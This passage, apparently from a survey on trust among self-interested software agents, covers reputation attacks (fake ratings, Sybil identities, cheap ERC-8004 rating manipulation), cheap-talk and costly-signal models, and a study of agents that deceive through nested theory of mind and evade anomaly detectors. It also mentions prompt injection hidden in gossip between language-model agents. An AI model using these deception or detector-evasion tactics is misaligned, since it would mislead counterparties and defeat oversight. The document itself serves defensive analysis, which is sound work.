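Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network with 60 ordinary good peers and three pre-trusted ones, then added malicious peers, up to 70% of the total. Malicious peers always supplied fake files and linked to the best-connected peers so that they would receive many requests. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

Downloaders chose among the peers offering a file with probabilities proportional to their scores. They also had a 10% chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers could be selected. In a separate test with 20 good peers, when downloaders always chose the peer with the highest score, one peer supplied almost every file it had.

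With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake when downloaders chose at random and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. The results were almost the same when the malicious peers vouched for one another. Two other strategies worked better for the attackers:

- Malicious peers sometimes supplied good files to earn trust. In a network of 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, this worked best when they supplied good files half the time, and 28% of all downloads were then fake.
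- Some malicious peers supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others that supplied only fakes. For every 500 good files they supplied, the attackers got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when each peer mixed good files with fakes.

Peers also compute the scores, and a peer that computed its own could lie about it. Several others therefore compute each peer's score, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group controlling over 40% of the network could influence these votes. They assume in their results that peers compute the scores correctly, so their figures for networks with 50% to 70% malicious peers are probably too favourable.

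### Attacks on ratings

Each defence against dishonest ratings also harms some honest agents:

| Attack | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| False praise | Discount witnesses whose past reports proved inaccurate | Reports from honest but unknown witnesses count for little |
| False blame | Count negative scores as zero, as EigenTrust does | A known cheat looks the same as a stranger |
| Colluding raters | Give pre-trusted agents a fixed share of trust | Somebody has to choose them, and one bad choice can corrupt the scores |
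| A good record built for one large betrayal | Give more weight to ratings from large transactions | Honest small sellers take longer to build a record |
| A fresh identity after a bad record | Treat newcomers worse, or charge them to join | Honest newcomers pay for other agents' cheating |

Jøsang and Ismail describe a real attempted fraud that combined several of these attacks. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

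Weighting sales by value makes it harder for a seller to build a reputation on small orders and then cheat on a large one. If a $900 order counts as one delivery and smaller orders count in proportion, twenty $20 orders count as 0.44 of a delivery, and a seller that has filled them all has a reputation score of 0.59. Without the weighting, the seller would score 0.95, enough for the agent to pay $900 in advance. But colluders can fake large sales as easily as small ones, so the system also needs evidence that money changed hands. Even that may not be enough, since a seller can pay itself through a second identity and lose only the transaction fees.

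Some betrayals are too rare for ratings to prevent. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads. After 99 good downloads and one bad one, such a peer still scores about 0.98 under the beta formula. Because a single virus can cause a large loss, the agent needs to limit L or check the file itself.

Honest complaints can also be scarce. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) reports that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, which they apparently avoided for fear of getting it in return. One buyer told Friedman and Resnick that after a mix-up, the seller sent him more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

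### Fresh identities and the burden on newcomers

Under the beta formula, a seller with two good deliveries and eight bad ones scores 0.25. If it registers again under a new name, its score rises to 0.5. Any system that treats newcomers better than known cheats gives cheats a reason to start over, and one party can repeat this many times in a Sybil attack.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random in pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, each gains nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. In every round a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but changing names is free.

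If players had to keep their names, they could cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who had just cheated. If they can change names freely, a cheater can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could instead all stop cooperating for a while whenever anyone cheats, but in a large population somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

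Having newcomers "pay their dues" does work. They cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. If 10% of players leave each round and mistakes are very rare, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer's first round is then worth about −0.05 on average, compared with 1.06 for an established player. This difference is just enough to make cheating and starting over unprofitable. Over a lifetime averaging ten rounds, each player loses about 0.53 of a possible 10.

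Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. They also found that starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is less efficient than making them transfer something to established players. For the purchasing agent, this suggests asking a new seller for a lower price instead of starting with tiny orders, as long as payment on delivery keeps the risk small.

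An entry fee makes the dues explicit, but it is hard to set when some players are much richer than others. Suppose a rich player values a unit of money a hundredth as much as a poor player does. To deter the rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee must exceed 100. A poor player who expects to gain only 10 in a lifetime will not join at that price.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and gives them only one pseudonym, ever, for a particular market. The intermediary signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper so that the signature appears on the letter inside. Players can still join without such an identifier, but others will treat them with suspicion. For artificial agents, the intermediary would have to check the principal's identity,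 since one company can run any number of agents.

### Paying for honest reports

An honest agent may have no reason to report because, as Jurca and Faltings note in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, a report helps the reporter's competitors. Praising another agent also lowers the reporter's own relative standing, and falsely blaming one raises it. A reputation system is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is in each agent's own interest.

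In one design, brokers buy and sell reports about agents' conduct. Before dealing with a partner, an agent buys the partner's reputation from a broker. Afterwards, it can sell the broker a report of 1 if the partner cooperated or 0 if the partner cheated. The broker pays only if the next agent's report about the same partner matches. The price of information is set to cover these payments, and agents that lie should gradually lose money.

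Suppose a seller cooperates with probability p each time. The probability that it behaves the same way twice is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5. For p = 0.9 it is 0.82, so if the next reporter is honest, a reporter receives the payment 82% of the time for an honest report and 18% of the time for reporting the opposite of what happened.

But an agent can earn more from another kind of lie, which is to report 1 every time. If the seller cooperates 90% of the time, this earns the payment 90% of the time, whatever the seller actually did. The agent knows this is likely to work because it has just bought a report of the seller's reputation. Jurca and Faltings avoid the problem by assuming that the seller will behave the same way next time. Without that assumption, their payments reward agents for repeating a seller's existing reputation, which would hide the first signs that a good seller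 had turned bad.

The scheme also depends on most other agents being honest, and Jurca and Faltings leave open how to reach that state. They simulated 10,000 trading agents and ten brokers, and when 1% of the agents lied, honest agents ended up richer. According to their analysis, if half the agents report the opposite of what they saw, every reputation approaches 0.5 and becomes useless. If half always report cheating instead, all reputations fall, but good agents still rank above bad ones.

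### ERC-8004: a public registry in use

TRAVOS, EigenTrust and the broker scheme were tested in simulations, whereas ERC-8004 is a working system that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and rate other people's agents. It began running on Ethereum in January 2026 and reached two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings by 13 May. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one working service address.

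An agent's owner or operator cannot rate it, but can get around this by creating another account. Raters do not have to show that they have ever dealt with the agent. To find groups of fake raters, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each rater and flagged raters who shared the same source. A shared source suggests a common owner but does not prove it.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
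|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The attack costs so little because the median agent needs only one more perfect rating to raise its average to 90. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the attack.

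The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Using the median instead of the mean would stop this attack, but a party that controls most of the raters could still manipulate the result. People have also used the rating field for revenue in dollars, response times and yes-or-no answers, so averaging all the entries is meaningless.

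The standard's designers did not intend buyers to rely on a simple average, which they warn is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. The specification requires users to choose which raters to include, and the designers expected other services to rate the raters. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist. A third part of the standard, a registry for independent checks of agents' work, was not running on any of the three blockchains during their study.

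A purchasing agent could still use the registry by counting only ratings from buyers it knows, or only those with proof of payment. But at most 0.6% of ratings on any of the three blockchains included such proof, so most agents would return to the newcomer's score of 0.5.

Early ratings on Ethereum also came mostly from a few accounts. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found 980 ratings of the first 10,000 registered agents, submitted by 197 accounts, one of which supplied 65.8% of them. Owners can transfer a registered identity, and 1,816 of these agents were transferred in the first part of the period. Some transfers may be innocent, such as a platform distributing identities to its users, but transfers also let a dishonest operator buy a good record instead of building one.

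### Gossip among language-model agents

Other recent work uses language models to produce and interpret reputations in words. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a simulated system in which agents form opinions of each other from direct encounters and decide after each encounter whether to gossip about it. A listener can then judge an agent it has never met and choose its partners instead of meeting them at random. Each agent also forms an opinion of its own reputation, which is meant to encourage it to behave well.

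Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, similarly let self-interested agents share open-ended gossip. In their experiments, the agents identified and shunned those that took help without giving it, and the system withstood malicious newcomers. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated when it served their interests, while chat models often cooperated even when it did not.

Gossip can explain why a delivery failed, which a score of 0 or 1 cannot. A buyer could learn that a seller was late because of a strike, and decide not to hold it against the seller. But a liar can invent an explanation, and the gossip could also contain a prompt injection, because a language model has to read it.

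## When a self-interested agent's message deserves belief

Knowing what a sender wants helps a receiver decide how much of a message to believe, even if the receiver cannot check any of it. For example, a purchasing agent knows that a seller that registered yesterday wants to sell toner, even though the seller has no ratings. Economists study this mainly through models of cheap talk, which means free, non-binding messages.

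### How much a biased adviser can say

Suppose the adviser is an agent that monitors the manufacturer's printers for the company that made them, so it knows how many toner cartridges the manufacturer will need next quarter. The purchasing agent wants to order exactly that many, but it knows only that the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The adviser earns a commission, so it would like the order to be 10 more than the manufacturer needs.

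If the purchasing agent believed every report, the adviser would turn a need of 40 into a report of 50. If the purchasing agent learned to subtract 10, the adviser would report 60, so no exact number can be credible. But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender in this position can still credibly report which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, works through the standard case. Let m be the true state, between 0 and 1, y the receiver's action and b the sender's bias. The receiver loses (y − m)² and the sender loses (y − m − b)². For the toner, 1 stands for 100 cartridges, and b is 0.1. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", depending on whether m is below or above a cutoff a:

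1. After "low", the receiver's best action is the midpoint of the low range, a/2. After "high", it is (a + 1)/2.
2. At the cutoff itself, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would switch messages for some values of m near the cutoff. Its preferred action there, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints.
3. The halfway point is (2a + 1)/4. Setting this equal to a + b gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

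With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, or a need of 30. The adviser can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30", and the purchasing agent orders 15 after the first message or 65 after the second. If the true need is 20, the adviser would like an order of 30. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "below 30".

A finer report is impossible here because N ranges fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and three ranges give 1.2 when b is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff between two ranges falls to zero and no message carries any information.

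| Adviser's bias | Ranges it can credibly distinguish | Receiver's average loss, compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cartridge | 7 | 4% |
| 5 cartridges | 3 | 19% |
| 10 cartridges | 2 | 37% |
| 20 cartridges | 2 | 73% |
| 25 cartridges or more | 1 | 100% |

The adviser is also worse off. Its average loss is the purchasing agent's plus b², so with a bias of 10 it loses about four times as much as it would if it could commit to reporting the exact number and the purchasing agent believed it.

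The table shows the most that cheap talk can achieve. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the adviser's messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, reports that Sobel and Crawford argued informally for expecting the most informative equilibrium, and that later work gave this some formal support. Agents that have never met may still fail to reach that equilibrium. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that the words are arbitrary and could as well be the names of football teams, so the two sides need a shared understanding of what "low" means.

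### Discounting by motive

In this example the adviser never has to say anything false. If it reports "72 cartridges", the purchasing agent treats this as "above 30" and orders 65. The discount depends on what the adviser stands to gain, so it applies even to an adviser with a perfect record. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, give an everyday case: someone may be a good guide to Japanese prints in general, but less so when she is selling one.

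The discount also depends on the direction of the message. "Low", which goes against the adviser's interest, narrows the need to a range of 30 cartridges, while "high" leaves a range of 70. Jiang describes a similar result by Morgan and Stocken about stock analysts, whose incentives may or may not match those of investors. Investors can believe bad news from such an analyst, but good news is less credible. A purchasing agent that suspects a review agent of working for the seller can likewise take a bad review more seriously than a good one.

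A sender can be biased on one question and neutral on another. A seller that gains from any sale isn't credible when it says "Buy this toner", because it would say so whatever the quality. But Wolitzky gives an example in which such a seller can credibly say which of two products is better. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. Without advice, the buyer expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller names the better product, that product's expected value and the probability of a sale both rise to 2/3. The buyer's average payoff rises from 0.63 to 0.72. This requires the seller to have no stake in which product it sells, and Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because a small private preference for selling one product could determine the recommendation.

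Asking a second adviser can also help. If both advisers know the truth but their reports conflict, the receiver can respond with an action that both dislike, such as ordering from neither company. Each then has a reason to tell the truth if it expects the other to. This would fail if the advisers colluded, and an honest mistake by either one would trigger the punishment. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which advisers reveal less when the receiver has other advisers or better outside information, and the receiver can end up worse off.

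All of this requires the receiver to know roughly what the sender wants. If the purchasing agent thinks the adviser's bias is 1 cartridge when it is really 20, it will trust the report far too much.

### Costly signals

Cheap talk limits what a sender can prove because honest and dishonest senders can send any message equally easily. A costly signal is credible because it is harder for dishonest senders to produce. The economist Michael Spence analysed education this way in 1973. If able people find a degree easier to earn, employers can treat it as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation, known as the handicap principle, for displays such as the peacock's tail, and Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical form in 1990.

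Let V be what a sender gains if the receiver believes it, and let the signal cost an honest sender c₁ and a deceptive one c₂. Only honest senders will use the signal if

c₁ < V < c₂

Suppose a seller can pay for an independent inspection of its warehouse. A well-run seller can pass for $40, while a badly run one would have to spend $150 putting its records in order. If being believed is worth $100 to the seller, the well-run seller gains $60 by passing and the badly run one would lose $50. Passing is then good evidence that the seller is well run, even if the inspection improves nothing.

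A high price alone would not have this effect. If the inspection cost both sellers $40, both would buy it, and if it cost both $120, neither would. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, stresses that the handicap principle depends on the difference in cost, not the absolute cost. For the same reason, paying a uniform sending fee is weak evidence that a sender is honest.

V also has to include everything the sender will earn from the signal. If a badly run seller can show one inspection certificate to 50 buyers and gain $100 from each, it will pay $150 for the certificate. Software agents can repeat an offer thousands of times, so a buyer needs either a signal that the seller must pay for in each transaction or one that costs more than the seller could earn from all the frauds it would support.

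Some signals are hard to fake. *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* describes gazelles that jump on the spot in front of predators. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the predator learns that a chase would probably fail, even though the two animals are enemies. An agent can similarly prove an ability, for example by translating a test page, but the test does not show that the agent will translate the real document faithfully.

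### Penalties and verifiable evidence

A penalty can make a claim credible without costing honest senders much. Suppose the toner seller places a deposit with a third party, which pays it to the buyer if the toner does not arrive. A reliable seller gets its deposit back. A seller that planned to take $900 and disappear gains nothing if the deposit is at least $900, but would still gain $400 if the deposit were only $500.

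Michaelian cites a model by Lachmann and colleagues in which signals can be free to send and still honest if receivers can verify them fairly easily and senders are penalized when a false one is discovered. A seller's promise to deliver meets the first condition, because the buyer will notice if the delivery fails. A seller's claim that nobody else could have offered a lower price may not, because the buyer might never find out whether it was true.

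A sender can also attach evidence that it can withhold but not forge, such as a courier's signed delivery records. Suppose four equally common types of seller deliver 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their orders on time, and buyers know that all of them have such records. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 60%, so the two best types gain by showing their records. This lowers the average of the silent sellers to 40%, so the 50% type also shows its records, and only the 30% type remains silent.

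In this case the purchasing agent should treat a seller's silence as a sign that its records are bad. The argument fails if some sellers have no records to show. A new seller may be silent for that reason, and a bad seller can then pretend to be new.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where an agent can lie without effort or penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible. Most claims between agents fall in between, since a liar may have to forge a document or risk losing a customer.

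### A listener that infers the speaker's agenda

A message can be true and still mislead. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A listener can guard against this by asking what else the speaker could have said.

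Suppose a seller is equally likely to be a good one, which delivers on time 80% of the time, or a bad one, which manages 20%. A review agent has seen ten of its deliveries and truthfully describes one that arrived on time. What the purchasing agent should conclude depends on how the reviewer chose that delivery:

- If the reviewer picked it at random, the report is four times as likely for a good seller as for a bad one. The probability that the seller is good rises from 50% to 80%.
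- If the reviewer mentions an on-time delivery whenever it has one, it could have made this report about nearly any good seller and about 89% of bad ones. The probability rises only to 53%.
- If the purchasing agent thinks the two kinds of reviewer are equally likely, the probability rises to 62%.

The purchasing agent in the last case learns less from a helpful reviewer than a credulous agent would, but a biased reviewer misleads it less. Fang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations. Credulous listeners, which assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were very easily persuaded. Vigilant listeners took longer to settle on an answer, but by considering what the speaker had chosen not to say, they inferred the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

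A listener may also have to learn what type of source it faces. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) gave people this task, with some sources that lied and others that reported selectively, and modelled their learning as Bayesian inference. The type matters because a source that always lies about a yes-or-no question is perfectly informative once the listener knows to reverse its answers. An adversary that expects this reversal can make its messages worthless by mixing lies with truths.

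Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, modelled a listener that considers both what the speaker will earn and how much the speaker cares about the listener. If the listener takes action a, the listener receives R_L(a) and the speaker receives R_S(a). The speaker tries to increase

λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

where λ measures benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker usually recommends whatever scores highest by this measure, but sometimes makes mistakes. The listener works backwards, using Bayes' rule to calculate how good the action must be for the speaker to have recommended it.

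For example, suppose a supplier is equally likely to save the manufacturer $100 or cost it $100, and an adviser who knows which may earn a commission for recommending it. With a moderate rate of mistakes, the probability that the recommended supplier is the good one is:

| Adviser's commission | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 88% | 97% |
| $100 | 66% | 96% |
| $300 | 50% | 92% |

A $300 commission makes the less benevolent adviser's recommendation uninformative, because the adviser would make it whether or not it was good advice. The same commission barely affects the more benevolent adviser's recommendation.

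Oktar and colleagues tested the model on people in the United States. In the first experiment, 626 participants read about recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine. The credit card was recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who earned either no bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses made people doubt the card more, but less so when they thought the speaker cared about them. The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.94 to 0.99 across the three scenarios.

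A much simpler rule, benevolence minus bonus, explained the overall answers about as well as the Bayesian model. Oktar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 555 participants, in which the speaker's reward was good news for the listener too. For instance, the speaker and the listener split the credit card bonus equally. Participants trusted the recommendation more as the bonus grew, as the Bayesian model predicted. The simple rule predicted the opposite, and its predictions correlated negatively with the average answers in all three scenarios.

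The second experiment is good evidence that people can take shared interests into account once they understand them. It is weaker evidence that people notice such interests unprompted, because the researchers explained how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 people who did not understand the link. The decisions were also hypothetical. Separate tests would be needed to show whether language models are similarly sensitive to motives.

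It helps the purchasing agent to know whether the adviser gains when the manufacturer loses. The agent has reason to doubt an adviser that earns a commission on every cartridge sold, but can be more confident in one that receives a share of the manufacturer's savings. The agent also has to avoid judging motives by whether it likes the message. Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, found that Bayesian learners that judge their sources as well as the claims can become unable to change their beliefs. For example, an agent that is sure a seller is honest might treat every complaint as proof that the complainer is biased.

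### Receivers' vigilance or senders' honesty

A system can rely on receivers to discount bad messages or on senders to be honest, and psychologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Sperber and colleagues hold that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which protect them from misinformation by others. People's interests rarely coincide exactly, so communication would not remain worthwhile for listeners who believed everything. Sperber and colleagues oppose vigilance to blind trust, not to trust in general, and compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone is watching where the others are going.

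Michaelian replies that this theory requires people to detect lies, and that they are bad at it. In experiments, they correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Michaelian attributes even this small advantage to a few transparent liars whom almost everyone catches. In some studies, young children prefer a "kind" puppet's testimony to a "mean" one's, but this shows little about detection because the experimenters had told the children which puppet was which.

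According to one view, communication works mainly because most speakers are honest. Lying takes mental effort, feels bad and can ruin a reputation, so people rarely do it, and listeners do well to believe by default and become suspicious only when something seems odd. Sperber's *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) replied that this honesty is itself largely an effect of listeners' vigilance.

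The cheap-talk model supports Sperber on this point. The adviser with a bias of 10 cartridges sends only true messages because the purchasing agent would not believe an exact number. An observer who counted lies would find none and might wrongly conclude that vigilance was unnecessary. Costly signals also depend on vigilance, since no seller would pay $40 for an inspection if buyers believed every seller. Both theories are therefore compatible with lies being rare.

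In the same model, vigilance can increase losses. If the purchasing agent ordered whatever the adviser reported, it would always buy 10 cartridges too many. Its average loss would be 12% of the loss without advice, compared with 37% when it discounts the report rationally. It cannot get this result just by deciding to trust the adviser, because after a report of 50 it would be tempted to order 40. But the manufacturer could let the adviser place the order directly. Wolitzky notes that such delegation can achieve more than cheap talk, because it removes the receiver's temptation to second-guess the advice. Here, delegation beats ignoring the adviser as long as the bias is below about 29 cartridges. With a bias of 40, it would nearly double the loss.

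Part of the disagreement is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian means catching a lie as someone tells it, and explicitly excludes discovering it later. Sperber and colleagues concede that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, and put more weight on how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. The formal models are closer to Sperber's kind of vigilance. They require a receiver that knows the sender's interests and withholds belief from claims without enough backing, even if it can't spot a lie from its delivery. Oktar's experiments suggest that people can withhold belief in this way when they know the incentives, though the experimenters told them what the incentives were, as with the puppets.

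Michaelian's explanation of honesty is also harder to apply to artificial agents. A program need not feel guilt, and inventing a lie may take almost no extra computation. Michaelian allows that believing by default may have worked better in small groups, where people could discover lies later, than in a world of many one-time encounters. An open market of agents is an extreme case of such a world, especially if a seller can change its name after each fraud. Operators can replace some of the missing deterrents with deposits, lasting identities and penalties, but until they do, a purchasing agent has little reason to assume that a stranger's agent is honest.

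## Detecting deception from an agent's behaviour

Even if a receiver cannot check a message, the sender's behaviour may suggest deception. For example, a seller's agent might tell the purchasing agent that it has only ten toner cartridges left, then offer fifty to another buyer an hour later. Or a seller's deliveries might be consistently slightly worse than an honest seller's would be. In both cases, the purchasing agent compares the seller's behaviour with a prediction of how an honest seller would behave, but a deceiver that can work out the prediction can try to match it.

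### Nested models of other agents

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others. It can be nested, as when a purchasing agent models a seller, including the seller's model of the purchasing agent, and so on. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) numbers the levels of nesting from −1, at which an agent does not model others' thinking. At every higher level, an agent assumes that the others are exactly one level below it.

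Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the paper, mention buyers that pretend to want one item so that the seller will lower the price of another. With two kinds of toner, A and B, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Wants A, so it asks about A |
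| 0 | Seller | Concludes from the question that the buyer wants A, and raises the price of A |
| 1 | Buyer | Wants A but asks about B, so that the seller raises the price of B and discounts A |
| 2 | Seller | Expects this trick, so it raises the price of A when the buyer asks about B |

A level-0 seller cannot detect a level-1 buyer's deception, because Bayesian updating only moves probability between explanations the seller already considers, and none of them includes a buyer that pretends. The seller could move up to level 2, but a level-3 buyer could then deceive it. It also cannot model buyers at every level, because a full model of a buyer that models the seller would have to contain the seller, including that same model.

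Modelling other agents' minds at deeper levels of nesting may stop helping in practice. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) cites research that found little benefit in going beyond second-order theory of mind, in which an agent models how others model its own mind.

### Deception in a repeated ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues simulated this kind of manipulation in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver, in multiples of 0.1. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts; otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

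The level 0 receiver knows three types of level −1 sender. Two are threshold senders, one aiming to keep at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. They start with very low offers and raise them after refusals, so the receiver does best to keep refusing until the offers stop rising. The third type makes random offers that refusals don't affect, so the receiver does best to accept whatever it offers.

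A level-1 sender exploits this by starting with a fairly high offer to pass as random. Suppose it offers 0.5, which a random sender does one time in 11 and a threshold sender only one time in 100. If the receiver starts with equal probabilities for the three types, its probability that the sender is random rises from 33% to 82%.

The level-1 sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so low offers never rule one out. In the simulations, the receiver believed throughout the game that it was facing a random sender. The level-1 sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold was 0.5.

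### Noticing that no known type fits

The solution that Alon and colleagues propose does not require the receiver to understand the trick. The receiver only has to notice that none of the senders it knows would behave this way. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of agents that plan while uncertain about each other. The ℵ (aleph) marks opponents outside the agent's model. After each offer, the receiver does the following:

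1. For each type of sender it knows, it simulates 200 sequences of offers.
2. It compresses each simulated sequence with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, the receiver rules out that type.
3. It also simulates how much it would have earned from each type. If its actual earnings are too high or too low, it rules out that type.
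4. Once it has ruled out every type, it switches to a defensive policy. A type that fails either test stays ruled out for the rest of the game.

In this game, the defensive policy is to refuse every later offer. This hurts an exploitative sender far more than the receiver. If eight rounds remain and the sender planned to keep 0.9 in each, it loses 7.2, while the receiver loses 0.8. The threat deters a level-1 sender, which can simulate the receiver and foresee the refusals. A sender that could not foresee them would lose these profits too, but only after some successful deception.

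With the detector in place, the level-1 senders still pretended to be random, but they had to do it more convincingly. They varied their offers and paid the receiver closer to what a random sender would have paid. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The settings determine how closely behaviour has to match the simulations. In that example, the receiver accepted total earnings only if they fell in the middle 40% of its simulations. With a genuinely random sender, the total would fall outside this range more than half the time after any given round, and the receiver would then rule that sender out for good. Strict settings therefore made the receiver reject random senders with whom it would have earned about 0.5 a round.

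No detector setting worked best against every sender. The deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.5 played only when the tests were lenient, because under strict ones it had to make offers that lost money. Against the deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1, some settings reduced the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with no detector.

### Bluffing in a zero-sum game

Alon and colleagues also tested the detector in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A random draw selects one of two games, and the players repeat it for 12 rounds. The row player chooses top or bottom, and the column player chooses left, middle or right. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the negative of each:

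| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game they are playing, but the column player never does. Both see each other's choices but learn their payoffs only at the end. The column player therefore has to infer the game from the row player's choices.

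Suppose the two players are playing game 1 and the row player knows it. A level −1 row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. It expects a payoff of 2 from top and 2/3 from bottom, so it chooses top. In game 2 it would choose bottom. A level-0 column player knows how the row player chooses in each game, so it infers game 1 from the choice of top. It then chooses middle, which limits its loss to zero.

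A level-1 row player chooses bottom to make the column player believe they are in game 2. The column player responds with left, which would be safe in game 2 but loses 4 in game 1. A level-2 column player sees through the bluff and chooses right, which earns it 2. If everyone followed these strategies exactly, the payoffs per round would be:

| Row player | Column player | Choices | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
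|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | Level 0 | Top, middle | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | Bottom, left | 4 | −4 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | Bottom, right | −2 | 2 |
| Level 1 with detector | Level 2 | Top, middle | 0 | 0 |

In the simulations, the level-1 bluffer finished an average of 7 points ahead of the level-0 player, compared with 8 in the table.

In the last row, the detector protects a bluffer from an opponent that reasons more deeply. A level-0 column player would hardly ever choose right in this situation, so the row player concludes that its opponent is outside its model. It then chooses the action with the best worst case. In game 1 this is top, which never earns less than zero, while bottom can lose 2. The column player can then do no better than middle, and neither side gains from deception.

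### When the detector is too suspicious

Alon and colleagues warn that an oversensitive detector could produce behaviour resembling paranoia. The detector finds a mismatch between the other agent's behaviour and the receiver's predictions, but the predictions may be wrong. The other agent may have made an innocent mistake or be an honest type that the designer left off the list. The earnings test also fails when the receiver earns too much, so the other agent may simply be more generous than expected. The designer can turn off that part of the test, but a deceiver could then use generosity to prepare a later betrayal.

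Permanently refusing to cooperate is a harsh response to an accident. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, and note that a warning may be enough if the agents can communicate. A purchasing agent that noticed an odd pattern of deliveries could ask the seller to explain it, or switch to payment on delivery, before permanently refusing to deal with that seller.

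A deeper opponent can also predict exactly when the detector will react and stop just short of triggering it. The detector then limits how much the opponent can take, but it does not show the receiver what the opponent is doing or intends, so the receiver may be just as vulnerable to a different trick next time.

### Learning to look innocent

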